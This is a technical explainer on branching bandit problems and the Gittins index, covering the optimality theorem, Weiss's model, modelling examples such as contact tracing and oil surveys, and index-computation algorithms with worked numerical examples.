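# Branching bandit problems: how to choose when each choice unlocks new options, and when a Gittins index policy is optimal

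## The bandit problem, the Gittins index, and what unlocking changes

In a branching bandit problem, a decision maker works on one option at a time, and working on an option can create new ones. Each piece of work takes time and yields a reward, which may be negative. For example, a laboratory that finishes one experiment may find two follow-ups worth running, and a repair shop that fixes one machine may find that three more have come in meanwhile. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. For a large class of these problems, the best policy is to compute a number for each available option, called its Gittins index, and always work on the option with the highest index. The index is named after John Gittins, who showed in the 1970s that this rule is optimal when the set of options is fixed. The fixed case is known as the multi-armed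 bandit, and it already contains most of the ideas needed for the branching case.

### One option at a time

The name comes from an imagined slot machine, or "bandit", with several arms, so the literature calls the options arms. At each step the decision maker pulls exactly one arm, which pays a reward and may change. The other arms pay nothing and stay frozen, meaning that they don't change until they are pulled. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, identifies this freezing as the assumption that makes the problem tractable.

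Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* illustrates the set-up with two options whose rewards come in a fixed order. The first gives 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 1 and so on, and the second gives 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7 and so on. Someone who takes two rewards from the second option, then five from the first, then two more from the second collects 5, 6, 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 2, 15. Switching away from an option only postpones its next reward, but a postponed reward is worth less. The total value is 5 + 6β + 3β² + 10β³ + …, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1−β) = 10 today. The same calculation applies to someone who does not discount future rewards but faces a 10% chance after each step that the process ends.

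In practice, the decision maker does not know future rewards, but does know each option's current state. The state is all the known information relevant to the option's future, such as how much of a job is done, or how many patients a drug has cured and how many it has not. It determines the expected reward of the next pull and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that chooses which option to pull based only on the current states of all the options.

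Dynamic programming, the standard method of working backwards from the value of later situations, solves this in principle. Write F(x₁, …, xₙ) for the most one can expect to earn when the n options are in states x₁ to xₙ. Pulling option i earns its reward now and leads, one discounted step later, to the same situation with only xᵢ changed, so

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = max over i of { rᵢ(xᵢ) + β · E[F(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)] },

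where xᵢ′ is the random next state of option i. The trouble is the number of such equations. As Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, notes, it is the product of the numbers of states of the separate options. Ten options with ten states each already make ten billion joint situations.

An index policy avoids this. It scores each option using only that option's own data and pulls the one with the highest score, so ten options with ten states each require ten small calculations instead of one large one. The computational effort grows only in proportion to the number of options (Russo, 2023, *Bandit processes and the Gittins Index Theorem*). However, scoring options separately would seem to ignore relevant information, because pulling one option means not pulling another, and how much that matters would seem to depend on what the others are.

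### Two definitions of the same number

The expected reward of the next pull does not work as a score because it ignores what the pull leads to. The Gittins index also accounts for later pulls, and its definition uses a stopping time, which is a rule for when to stop that depends only on what has happened so far. "Stop after the second failure" is a stopping time. Weber's counterexample is David Kendall's advice for perfect toast, which is to stop seven seconds before it starts to smoke. This is not a stopping time because it depends on when the smoke will start.

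Take a single option in state x, and let τ be a stopping time that allows at least one pull. The Gittins index is

G(x) = the highest value, over all τ ≥ 1, of E[Σ βᵗrₜ] / E[Σ βᵗ],

with both sums running from t = 0 to τ − 1, and rₜ standing for the reward of the pull at step t. The numerator is the discounted reward up to the stop, and the denominator is the discounted time up to the stop. So the index is the best rate of pay that the option offers to somebody free to walk away at a well-chosen moment.

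Suppose β = 0.9 and an option gives a reward of 1 on the first pull, 10 on the second and nothing after that. The rewards are not random, so a stopping time is just a number of pulls.

| Pulls before stopping | Discounted reward | Discounted time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 5.26 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 3.69 |

The index is 5.26. If the alternative is a steady income of 4 per step, a decision maker who looks only at the next payment prefers 4 to 1, so they take the steady income at every step and earn 4/(1−0.9) = 40. Someone who follows the index pulls the first option twice, because 5.26 is more than 4, and then switches to the steady income, earning 1 + 9 + 0.81 × 40 = 42.4. If the steady income is 6, which is more than the index, taking it throughout earns 60, while starting with the two pulls earns 10 + 0.81 × 60 = 58.6.

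This comparison with a sure alternative is itself a way to define the index. Suppose that the decision maker has just the one option, plus a standing offer of a retirement reward m, a one-off sure payment for stopping for good. Retiring at once yields m. Pulling until τ and retiring then yields E[Σ βᵗrₜ] + m·E[β^τ]. Pulling is therefore at least as good as retiring at once if, for some τ,

E[Σ βᵗrₜ] ≥ m · (1 − E[β^τ]).

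Because 1 − β^τ equals (1−β)(1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)), the right-hand side is (1−β)m times the expected discounted time up to τ. Dividing both sides by that time gives the condition that (1−β)m is at most the ratio in the first definition. Starting the option and retiring are therefore equally good when m = G(x)/(1−β).

In the example, retiring immediately and retiring after two pulls are worth the same when m = 52.63, since 10 + 0.81 × 52.63 = 52.63. The two definitions differ only by the factor 1−β, because the ratio expresses an option's value as income per step and the retirement reward expresses it as a lump sum. Multiplying every option's score by the same positive constant doesn't change their ranking, so either definition can be used.

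Weber replaces the lump sum for retiring with a steady income, which shows that making retirement permanent loses nothing, even though in the real problem one can always come back to an option. Drawing the income teaches the decision maker nothing new and leaves the option frozen, so if switching to the income was right at one step, staying with it is right at the next. The Gittins index can also be read in a third way, as a price: the most a gambler would pay per pull for the right to keep playing, with the freedom to quit at any point. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the threshold price still worth paying for further play.

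The freedom to quit is why uncertainty tends to raise an index. Weber's example is a choice between drugs of unknown effectiveness, where the decision maker begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and wants the greatest discounted number of cures, with β = 0.9. A drug with one success and two failures so far has an expected success rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. Another, with five successes and six failures, has a better expected rate, 0.46, but an index of 0.5156. The less tested drug narrowly deserves the next patient. If it is good, there are many more patients to benefit, and if it is bad, the doctor can drop it. (Weber's slides give the two rates as 0.4286 and 0.4667, which counts the starting assumption twice, but the conclusion is the same.)

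### The theorem for a fixed set of options

The Gittins index theorem states that, for a fixed set of options, always pulling the one with the highest current index maximises the expected total discounted reward. As above, it assumes that only one option is pulled at a time, that options evolve independently and change only when pulled, that the discount factor is constant, and that there is no final date. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, state a modern version that includes the converse, that a policy is optimal only if it always picks an option with the highest index, though ties can be broken either way. Their version also covers some undiscounted problems, provided that each option reaches an end state in finite time.

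In the earlier example, the indices start at 5.26 and 4, so the decision maker first pulls the option that pays 1. Its index then rises to 10, because its next payment is 10 and it pays nothing after that. Once that payment is made, its index falls to 0, and the decision maker takes the steady income from then on. Each option's index is calculated without using any information about the other option.

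People who knew the problem well did not expect such a strong result. Peter Whittle, who later extended the theorem to growing sets of options, told a story about a well-known colleague who was asked how he would react to news that the multi-armed bandit problem had been solved. The colleague replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

### What unlocking changes

In the fixed case, pulling an option changes its state. Wu and Zhou (2013), in *Open Bandit Processes with Uncountable States and Time-Backward Effects*, follow Whittle in treating an option in a new state as a new option, which makes branching a small extension. A pull then uses up the old option, and whatever replaces it is called its children. Each option's kind is called its type. The ordinary bandit is the special case in which each pull yields exactly one child. In a branching bandit, a pull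 can yield several children or none, and their number and types are random. All the other options still stay as they were.

The set of available options, called the frontier, now grows and shrinks depending on what the decision maker chooses. This makes dynamic programming even harder, because the joint state of the options is no longer a list of fixed length.

An option's worth also changes, because it must include the best use of the options it opens. In the fixed case, the only decision after the first pull was when to stop. With several children, we must also decide which to pull first, then which of their children, and so on. Wu and Zhou therefore define the index as the highest ratio achievable by jointly choosing a stopping time and a policy for selecting among the option's descendants. They divide by 1 − E[β^D], where D is the total time until stopping, so their index is on the same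 scale as the retirement reward.

We can extend the example, still with β = 0.9, to an option that pays 1 and unlocks two children, which pay 10 and 6, once each. Stopping after the better child gives 10/1.9 = 5.26, as before. Continuing to the other child gives (1 + 9 + 0.81 × 6)/2.71 = 5.48, so the parent's index on the income scale is 5.48. Pulling the weaker child first would give only 5.35. If the weaker child paid 5 instead of 6, including it would lower the ratio to 5.18, so the best plan would stop before reaching it and the parent's index would be 5.26. The weaker child would still have value, and the decision maker might well pull it later, but it would not raise the parent's index.

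A parent's index takes into account its own reward and those of its descendants, but only as long as the descendants keep up the rate of reward. Wu and Zhou give the general stopping rule, which is to work through the descendants, highest index first, until all that remain have a lower index than the parent.

The index policy remains optimal even though the decision maker who has pulled a parent need not pull its children next and may have a better option elsewhere on the frontier. Weber pictures the options as balls on a golf course. The player hits one ball at a time, and in the branching case a ball splits into many when hit. The argument for the fixed case still works with little change, but it requires the new balls to come from the ball just hit, or at least from a process that is the same for every stroke. Scully and Terenin warn that the policy is no longer optimal if new options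 can appear arbitrarily.

The generality of the branching theorem is not fully settled. The early proofs assumed finitely many types. Wu and Zhou removed that restriction for discounted problems, allowing a continuum of types, under a condition that ensures discounted time keeps advancing. Scully and Terenin know of no proof for branching problems as general as their theorem for fixed sets of options, though they think one should be feasible. The existing results already cover a fair range of applications. *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (2025) uses them to choose whom to test next in a network. When the network has no loops, the results apply exactly.

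The branching problem is nearly as old as the theorem for fixed sets. Gittins and Jones presented the index at a meeting in 1972 and published it in 1974. Wu and Zhou credit Nash's 1973 Cambridge doctoral thesis as the first investigation of the branching problem, in which options give rise to new ones. In 1974 Klimov independently published an index rule for a queue in which customers of several classes may rejoin after service, with long-run average cost as the objective instead of a discounted total. Meilijson and Weiss extended Klimov's result to branching bandits in 1977, again for averages. Whittle's *Arm-Acquiring Bandits* (1981) treated the discounted problem with new projects continually appearing, derived a formula for what the index policy earns, and checked that it satisfies the dynamic programming equation. Whittle assumed that every pull takes one unit of time. Weiss's *Branching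 bandit processes* (1988) dropped that restriction, and its model, with pulls of random length and random numbers of children of each type, has become the standard one. Tsitsiklis's *A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem* (1994) gave an elementary proof for fixed sets and indicated how to extend it to Weiss's and Klimov's problems.

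## Writing a problem as a branching bandit

To use the index rule, one first has to describe the problem as a list of types. Weiss's model in *Branching bandit processes* specifies what the description must contain, and most of the skill is in choosing the types so that the model's assumptions hold.

### Weiss's model

There are L types of option, numbered 1 to L. A pull of an option of type i lasts a random time Vᵢ. When the pull ends, it gives a reward Cᵢ and produces Nᵢⱼ new options of each type j. The pulled option disappears, and the others do not change.

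Within one pull, these quantities can depend on each other. For example, an experiment that runs long may also suggest more follow-ups. Different pulls must be independent once we know their types. *Conservation Laws, Extended Polymatroids and Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bertsimas and Niño-Mora, 1993) also bars the decision maker from breaking off a pull halfway, using knowledge of the future, or sitting idle while an option is available.

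Because two options of the same type are interchangeable, the state of the whole problem is just a list n of counts, with nᵢ options of type i available. The aim is still the highest expected discounted reward. If F(n) is the most one can expect to earn from the counts n, then

F(n) = max over i with nᵢ > 0 of E[β^Vᵢ · (Cᵢ + F(n − eᵢ + Nᵢ))],

where eᵢ stands for the one option of type i that the pull uses up, and Nᵢ is the list of children it yields.

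In Weiss's model, the reward arrives at the end of a pull, whereas in the examples so far it arrived at the start. We can convert by discounting the reward back to the start, which gives rᵢ = E[β^Vᵢ · Cᵢ]. If every pull lasts one step, this multiplies every reward by β and doesn't change the ranking. A modeller needs only the reward's discounted average, not its spread, but does need to know how the children vary, because the decision maker sees which ones appear before choosing what to do next.

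A pull always uses up the option, so an option that stays available must have a child of its own type. A steady income of 4 per step is a type with duration 1, reward 4 and one child of its own type. An experiment that works 30% of the time and can be retried after a failure has a child of its own type with probability 0.7. If each failure makes success less likely, the child is a different type, "the same experiment after one failure".

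### Choosing the types

One pull should cover the work between one point where the decision maker can switch and the next. For scheduling jobs, Scully and Terenin likewise advise representing interruptible work as many short steps and uninterruptible work as a single long one.

This choice can change an index greatly. Suppose β = 0.9 per day, and a repair pays 10 on completion and takes either one day or ten, with equal probability. If the mechanic must finish the repair after starting it, the expected discounted reward is 6.24 and the expected discounted time is 3.76, so the index is 1.66. If the mechanic can put the repair aside after a day, the best plan is to work on it for one day and then reconsider, so the index is 4.5. A repair left unfinished after that day becomes a child with an index of 0.63. If the alternative is a steady income of 3 a day, a mechanic who wrongly treats the repair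 as one block never starts it.

A type also has to include everything known that helps predict the option's duration, reward and children. In the drug example, this is the record of successes and failures. Scully and Terenin write it as a pair (a, b). Under the starting assumption used earlier, a is one more than the number of successes and b is one more than the number of failures. A pull of type (a, b) has an average reward of a/(a+b). Its child is (a+1, b) with probability a/(a+b), and (a, b+1) otherwise. The drug with one success and two failures is type (2, 3), which gives the expected rate of 0.40. Learning about an option is therefore represented as a change of type. Weiss assumed finitely many types and this example has infinitely many, but a modeller can keep the number finite by no longer updating after a few hundred trials, when one more result hardly changes the estimate.

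The same approach handles correlation between a parent and its child. Suppose that a geological survey costs 1 and comes out good or bad with equal probability. It unlocks a well that costs 4 to drill and pays 10 if it strikes oil, which happens with probability 0.8 after a good survey and 0.2 after a bad one. Because the chance of striking oil depends on the survey's outcome, we need two types of well, "well after a good survey" and "well after a bad survey". Given the well's type, the result of drilling doesn't depend on anything else in the past. This also works for a whole tree of results in which each depends on the one above it.

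After fixing the types, the modeller lists the possible outcomes of pulling each one, with their probabilities, durations, rewards and children. The children of one pull can be correlated in number and type, as when a survey might reveal either three good sites or none. But once the children are on the frontier, pulling one must not change what we expect from another.

Weiss's model forbids idling, so the decision maker cannot stop while options remain. After a bad survey, drilling the well loses 2 on average, but a decision maker with no other options would have to drill it anyway. Adding an option that takes one step, pays 0 and has itself as its only child solves this problem. Its index is 0, so the decision maker works only on options whose index is above 0 and otherwise does nothing. If the drilling crew could earn 3 a day elsewhere, this extra option should pay 3 instead.

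A branching bandit can include costs for waiting, as Bertsimas and Niño-Mora's does, even though its options do nothing until someone pulls them, because we can convert those costs into rewards. Suppose that a broken machine loses 5 a day until somebody repairs it. With β = 0.9, losing 5 a day forever is worth −50. We can charge 50 when the machine breaks and refund 50 when the repair is complete, which comes to the same total. If the repair uncovers two new faults that each lose 2 a day, it also brings a new charge of 2 × 20 = 40, so its net reward is 10. In general, if an option of type i costs cᵢ per step while it waits, a pull earns an extra (cᵢ − Σⱼ Nᵢⱼcⱼ)/(1−β) on completion.

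### Ordinary bandits and prerequisites

In an ordinary bandit, where each pull lasts one step and yields one child, a type is a label for both the option and its state, so ten different options with ten states each need 100 types. These types form ten families. A pull never leads from one family to another, and the index of a type depends only on its own family. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora point out that branching bandits don't in general split up this way, because a pull can produce children of any type. They also show that Whittle's problem with continually appearing projects can be written as a branching bandit, where the children of a pull are the project's own next state plus any new projects that arrived in the meantime.

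A set of tasks with prerequisites can be written as a branching bandit if each task has at most one prerequisite. Each task has its own type and appears at most once, and its children are the tasks it unlocks. For example, a pilot study might unlock a full trial and a manufacturing plan if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails. A task with two prerequisites would have two parents, which Weiss's model doesn't allow.

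### A worked case: contact tracing

During an epidemic, a contact tracer has a list of people who may have caught the disease and can follow up with only one at a time. *Optimizing the order of actions in contact tracing* (Meister and Kleinberg, 2021) shows that a simplified version of this problem is a branching bandit. In the model, tracing begins only after the infection has stopped spreading, as it might in a lockdown. At each step the tracer queries, or tests, one person. An infected person receives treatment and names their contacts, who join the frontier. Testing an uninfected person yields no benefit and no new names. The treatment's benefit shrinks by a constant factor for each day the person has been infected.

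In their small example, an infected person has named two contacts, X and Y. They met X one day before the spread stopped, and Y on the last day. If X caught the infection, X may have passed it on to someone else on the last day, a possible contact called Z, whereas Y had no time to meet anybody. The benefit halves with each day, so β = 1/2. X is infected with probability 1/2 and met Z with probability 2/3. If both hold, Z is infected with probability 3/4. Y is infected with probability p. Written as a branching bandit, the problem looks like this:

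| Option | Outcome | Probability | Reward before discounting | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | not infected | 1/2 | 0 | none |
| X | infected, met nobody | 1/6 | 1/2 | none |
| X | infected, met Z | 1/3 | 1/2 | Z |
| Y | infected | p | 1 | none |
| Y | not infected | 1 − p | 0 | none |
| Z | infected | 3/4 | 1 | none |
| Z | not infected | 1/4 | 0 | none |

Y and Z have no children, so their indices are their expected rewards, p and 0.75. X alone has an expected reward of 0.25, but querying X, and then Z if it turns up, raises the ratio to (0.25 + ½ · ⅓ · ¾)/(1 + ½ · ⅓) = 0.321, which is X's index. The tracer should start with Y if p is above 0.321 and with X if p is below it.

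Meister and Kleinberg work out the expected benefit of every order for two values of p, and the results agree with the indices. When p = 1/2, the best order is Y, X, Z, with an expected benefit of 0.69, against 0.58 for X, Z, Y. When p = 5/16, the best order is X, Z, Y, at 0.505, just ahead of Y, X, Z at 0.500. Here Y still has a higher expected benefit than X on the next query alone, but X goes first because it offers a chance of finding Z.

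In the general problem, Meister and Kleinberg give each person a category, made up of their recency (how many steps before the end of the spread they were exposed) and their role, such as their job. The chance that someone is infected can depend on both their own category and that of their parent, the person who named them, so their type is the pair (parent's category, own category). With 14 recencies and 5 roles, there are 70 categories and 4,900 types. A query lasts one step. If the person is infected, which has a probability set by their type, the query gives the benefit for their category and adds children drawn from that category's distribution of contacts. Otherwise it gives no benefit and adds no children. Each query changes the frontier and the total benefit with the same probabilities as the corresponding pull, so the bandit reproduces the tracing problem exactly, and an optimal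 policy for one is optimal for the other.

Two of the model's assumptions keep people on the waiting list from changing type. The spread has stopped, so nobody gains new contacts while they wait. Everyone's infection gets older, but each step of waiting multiplies everyone's benefit by the same factor, so ordinary discounting accounts for the delay without anyone changing type. If treatment instead became useless after, say, the tenth day, people would change type while waiting and the reduction would fail. Meister and Kleinberg leave tracing during an ongoing outbreak to separate work.

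The reduction guarantees that some fixed ranking of types is optimal, but finding the ranking takes further analysis. When every exposed person has the same chance of infection, Meister and Kleinberg prove that the tracer should always query the most recently exposed person, even though people exposed earlier have had time to meet more contacts. To see why, suppose we have already put everyone with a recency below k at the top of the ranking and want to know who comes next. Whichever remaining person we query, the follow-up work that takes priority is the same on average, because it consists of the contacts they made in the last k steps. Their older contacts go back into the queue. The remaining people therefore differ only in the benefit of querying the person themselves, which is greatest for the most recently exposed.

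The ranking changes if infection became less likely with each day of the outbreak. Recent contacts are then less likely to be infected, but offer a larger benefit if they are. If the chance falls more slowly than the benefit rises, there is an optimal ranking under which the tracer always picks either the most recent or the least recent person available. If the two balance exactly, every order is equally good. If the chance falls faster, the least recent person goes first.

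In a third version, the chance of infection is lower the longer the parent had been infected when the two met. Among equally recent contacts, those who met the parent soonest after the parent became infected then go first. The type must therefore include the parent's recency, even though that recency doesn't affect the benefit of treating the child.

Health agencies already sort contacts into groups and work through the groups in a set order. For example, North Carolina's COVID-19 protocol ranked contacts by recency but put anyone linked to a cluster of cases first. In Meister and Kleinberg's model, a policy of this form is optimal if the groups reflect all the relevant differences between contacts and are in the right order.

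### Common mistakes

Omitting something learned earlier from an option's type can reverse a decision. In the oil example, a modeller might use a single type, "well", with the average success rate of 0.5. Drilling then appears to earn 1 on average, and the survey followed by drilling earns −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so the project doesn't look worth starting. With two types of well, the company drills only after a good survey and expects −1 + 0.9 × ½ × 4 = 0.8. The survey is valuable only because the company can act on its result, which a model with a single type can't represent. A modeller can check for this mistake by imagining two options of the same type with different histories. If there is any reason to prefer one, the type is missing something. Including too much is safer, since irrelevant detail adds computation but doesn't make the answer wrong.

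An option's type can't include the calendar date, because the date changes at every step, even for options that nobody is working on. A problem with an option that expires on Friday therefore needs a different model. The type can include how often someone has worked on the option, or how long that work took, since those change only when someone works on it.

It is also easy to count a child's value twice. In a branching bandit, a pilot study's reward should cover only the pilot, not the trial it might lead to. The trial has its own reward, collected if anyone runs it, and the index calculation already takes that into account.

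Finally, options can affect each other in ways that the types don't show. In *A General Model for the Scheduling of Alternative Stochastic Jobs*, Fay and Glazebrook (1989) consider a set of alternative jobs, only one of which has to succeed. Once one succeeds, the others become pointless even though nobody has worked on them, so they aren't frozen in Weiss's sense. *Index Policies and a Novel Performance Space Structure* covers a related problem where the reward for a job depends on which other types of job are present. That problem still has an optimal policy based on Gittins indices, but the policy needs two sets of them. Giving each type an average reward instead would change the problem being solved.

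## Computing the index when there are finitely many types

A parent's index includes a descendant's reward only if the descendant has a higher index than the parent. Computing an index therefore requires knowing which types rank above it, so we compute the indices from highest to lowest. The type with the highest index has no descendants that rank above it, so its index is the reward per unit of discounted time from a single pull. The second-highest index can include descendants' rewards only from the top type, the third-highest only from the top two types, and so on.

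### The largest-first algorithm

With finitely many types, we can find every index in as many rounds as there are types:

1. For each type, divide the expected discounted reward of one pull by its expected discounted duration. The type with the highest ratio ranks first, and that ratio is its index.
2. For every type that has no rank yet, consider a long pull: pull the option, then keep pulling its descendants of ranked types, highest rank first, until none remain. Divide the expected discounted reward of the long pull by its expected discounted duration.
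3. The type with the highest of these new ratios ranks next, and the ratio is its index.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every type has a rank. Ties can go either way.

Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc published this method for ordinary bandits in 1985. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, call it the largest-remaining-index algorithm. Tsitsiklis's short proof that the ranking is optimal uses induction over the same rounds.

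A long pull has a random duration T, both because single pulls can vary in length and because the number of descendants varies. Its discounted time is again (1 − β^T)/(1 − β), so the ratio in step 2 is

(1 − β) · E[discounted reward of the long pull] / (1 − E[β^T]).

If the descendants keep producing more descendants and the long pull never ends, β^T counts as 0 and the formula still works.

We leave lower-ranked descendants out of the ratio because, like the weaker child that yielded 5 in the earlier example, they would only lower it. In each round, we don't yet know the indices of the unranked types, so we leave them all out, including some that may belong in a type's long pull. The ratio is still correct for the type that should be ranked next, because every descendant with a higher index already has a rank. For the other types, the ratio may be too low, but it can't be too high, because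 it is a rate that the type can achieve. So no type is ranked too early.

### A worked example

Suppose that every pull lasts one step and β = 0.9. There are three types, which we can think of as gold, silver and prospecting:

- G pays 10 and has no children.
- S pays 3 and has no children.
- P costs 1. With probability 1/2 it unlocks two G's, and otherwise it unlocks nothing.

In the first round the ratios are 10 for G, 3 for S and −1 for P, so G ranks first with an index of 10.

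In the second round, S still has a ratio of 3. The long pull of P now includes any G's that it unlocks. Half the time, two G's follow, one and two steps later. This adds ½ × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.855 to the expected discounted time and 8.55 to the expected reward. The ratio is (−1 + 8.55)/(1 + 0.855) = 4.07, so P ranks second. The formula with T gives the same denominator. The long pull takes one step or three with equal probability, so E[β^T] = 0.8145 and the discounted time is 0.1855/0.1 = 1.855. S comes last with an index of 3, and the order is G, P, S.

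We can check this by starting with one P and one S on the frontier. Pulling P first gives a reward of −1. If it succeeds, the two G's and then S add 9 + 8.1 + 2.19 = 19.29, and if it fails, S adds 2.7. The expected total is −1 + ½ × 19.29 + ½ × 2.7 = 9.99. The expected total from pulling S first is 3 − 0.9 + ½ × (8.1 + 7.29) = 9.80, so P should indeed go first.

Someone who ranks the types by immediate reward puts S ahead of P and loses 0.20. The loss is small because this delays P by only one step. If the silver never ran out and S gave 3 at every step, the same person would never prospect and would earn 30, while prospecting once and then returning to the silver would earn 32.0.

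If a successful P unlocks only one G, P's index is (−1 + 4.5)/(1 + 0.45) = 2.41 and the order becomes G, S, P. With one P and one S, pulling S first earns 6.15, compared with 6.07 for pulling P first. Ranking by immediate reward now gives the right answer, but only because P has become worse.

A ratio can also change between rounds. Suppose that in this second version, success unlocks an S as well as the one G. P's ratio is still 2.41 in the second round, when only G has a rank. Once S ranks above P, P's long pull includes the extra S and the ratio rises to 2.54, which is P's index. In the original version with two G's, an extra S would not change P's index, because P ranks above S and including the S would lower the ratio from 4.07 to 3.89.

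### Loops and multiple children

In that example, no option ever returns to an earlier state. Often an option can, and a long pull may then pass through the same ranked types many times. Chakravorty and Mahajan work through an ordinary option with four states, whose rewards are 16, 19, 30 and 4, with β = 0.75. State 3 ranks first, with an index of 30. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.8, so its ratio in the second round is (16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30)/(1 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 21.25. State 2 has a higher immediate reward but leads to state 3 with probability only 0.1, so its ratio is 19.77. State 1 therefore ranks second.

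In the third round, the long pull from state 2 can move to state 1 or state 3, then back and forth between them, before it leaves both. To handle this, write tᵢ for the expected discounted time of a long pull that starts in state i. The transition probabilities give

t₁ = 1 + 0.75 × (0.1t₁ + 0.8t₃),
t₂ = 1 + 0.75 × (0.5t₁ + 0.1t₃),
t₃ = 1 + 0.75 × 0.2t₁.

The solution has t₂ = 1.815. Replacing the 1s with the rewards of the three states gives an expected discounted reward of 36.98 from state 2, so the index of state 2 is 20.37. State 4 comes last with an index of 13.24, which is more than three times its immediate reward because it usually leads to state 2.

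These equations are linear because each pull has exactly one child. With several children, the time to clear them all is the sum of the times for each, and discounting turns the sum into a product. Write φᵢ for E[β^T] when the long pull starts with type i. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora show that

φᵢ = E[β^Vᵢ · Πⱼ φⱼ^Nᵢⱼ],

where Vᵢ is the duration of the pull itself, Nᵢⱼ is the number of children of type j, and the product runs over the ranked types only.

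For example, suppose that each G has a 1/4 chance of revealing two more G's. Clearing a G and everything that follows from it then has φ = 0.9 × (3/4 + φ²/4). The solution between 0 and 1 is φ = 0.83, which corresponds to 1.70 units of discounted time. With many types there is usually no neat solution, but we can start with every φ at 0 and substitute repeatedly until the values settle. If no type can be its own descendant, a single pass that starts with the types that have no children is enough. This holds in Meister and Kleinberg's contact-tracing model, since infected people can pass the disease only to those they meet after catching it.

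We can compute the rewards without solving more equations. Once we have cleared the higher types, clearing a ranked type earns, on average, its index per unit of discounted time. The reward of a long pull is therefore its first reward plus, for each ranked type, the index times the extra discounted time that including the type adds. For P this is −1 + 10 × 0.855.

The product in the equation also means that average numbers of children are not enough to compute an index. P unlocks one G on average, but if it always unlocked exactly one, its index would be (−1 + 9)/1.9 = 4.21 instead of 4.07, because no G would have to wait for another.

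### The linear programming view

Bertsimas and Niño-Mora derive the same ranking by a different method, which also shows how much reward a wrong ranking loses. They describe a policy by the expected discounted time xᵢ that it spends on each type i. These times determine the policy's expected reward, which is the sum over types of xᵢ times the reward rate of a single pull. In the example with two G's, this is 10x_G + 3x_S − x_P.

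Starting from one P and one S, there are four possible orders of work:

| Order of work | x_P | x_G | x_S | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, any G's, S | 1 | 0.855 | 0.8145 | 9.99 |
| S, P, any G's | 0.9 | 0.7695 | 1 | 9.80 |
| P, one G, S, the other G | 1 | 0.8145 | 0.855 | 9.71 |
| P, S, any G's | 1 | 0.7695 | 0.9 | 9.40 |

The three times add up to 2.67 in every row because the order of work doesn't change the total amount of work, as long as nobody sits idle.

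A similar rule holds for P and S alone. In expected discounted time, a pull of P together with the G's it unlocks takes 1.855 times as long as the pull alone, so we give x_P a weight of 1.855. The weighted total 1.855x_P + x_S is 2.67 in the first two rows, where each G is pulled as soon as it appears. In the other two rows, where S delays a G, the total is 2.71 and 2.76.

Bertsimas and Niño-Mora prove that every set of types obeys a rule of this kind, and they call these rules generalized conservation laws. The weight of each type in the set is the discounted time needed to pull it and clear all its descendants outside the set, divided by the discounted time of the pull alone. Any policy that gives priority to all types outside the set minimizes the weighted total of the xᵢ in the set. For the set of all types, the weights are 1 and the total is the same under every policy.

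With L types this gives 2^L − 1 constraints, one for each non-empty set of types. Together they describe exactly the combinations of times that policies can achieve if they may choose at random. This performance region is a polyhedron called the base of an extended polymatroid. Its corners come from the policies that follow a fixed ranking of types. In the example, the region is a triangle whose corners are the first, second and fourth rows of the table, and the third row lies on the edge between the first and the fourth. A linear function over such a region reaches its maximum at some corner, so some fixed ranking is optimal.

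Maximizing a linear function under linear constraints is a linear program. It would normally be hopeless to solve one with 2^L − 1 constraints for more than a few dozen types, but here an adaptive greedy algorithm needs only L rounds. It attaches a price to one constraint per round:

1. The price of the set of all types is the highest reward rate, which is 10. It belongs to G, so we remove G from the set.
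2. For each remaining type, we take its reward rate, subtract the earlier prices times the type's weights in those sets, and divide by its weight in the new set. This gives (−1 − 10)/1.855 = −5.93 for P and 3 − 10 = −7 for S. The higher number, −5.93, is the price of the set {P, S}, and we remove P.
3. For S, the same calculation gives 3 − 10 + 5.93 = −1.07, which is the price of the set {S}.

A type's index is the sum of the prices of all the sets that contain it. That is 10 for G, 10 − 5.93 = 4.07 for P, and 10 − 5.93 − 1.07 = 3 for S. Each price after the first is the change from one index to the next, so the two algorithms do the same calculation in different forms. If no type has children, all the weights are 1 and sorting the types once by reward rate is enough. With children, the weights depend on which types remain, so the algorithm has to recompute the scores after each removal.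 Klimov's rule for queues comes from the same algorithm.

The prices, known as dual variables in linear programming, also give an upper bound on what any policy can earn. Multiplying each price by the minimum total for its set and adding the results gives 10 × 2.6695 − 5.93 × 2.6695 − 1.07 × 0.8145 = 9.99. The index policy earns this amount, so no policy can do better.

We can also calculate the exact loss from a mistake. Pulling S first raises x_S from its minimum of 0.8145 to 1, and multiplying this increase of 0.1855 by the price of 1.07 gives the loss of 0.20 found earlier. If two types that are next to each other in the ranking have nearly equal indices, the price between them is close to 0, so swapping them causes only a small loss. Small errors in solving the equations for φ are therefore not a serious problem.

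A ranking stays optimal as long as every price after the first is zero or negative, so it is easy to test how sensitive the ranking is to the inputs. In the example, P's cost could rise from 1 to 2.98 before S ranked above it. With the cost at 1, P stays ahead of S until β falls below about 0.68.

### How long the computation takes

For an ordinary option with n states, the plain largest-first algorithm solves two linear systems in each round, one for time and one for reward. Niño-Mora (2007), in *A (2/3)n³ fast-pivoting algorithm for the Gittins index and optimal stopping*, counts about n⁴/3 arithmetic operations in total.

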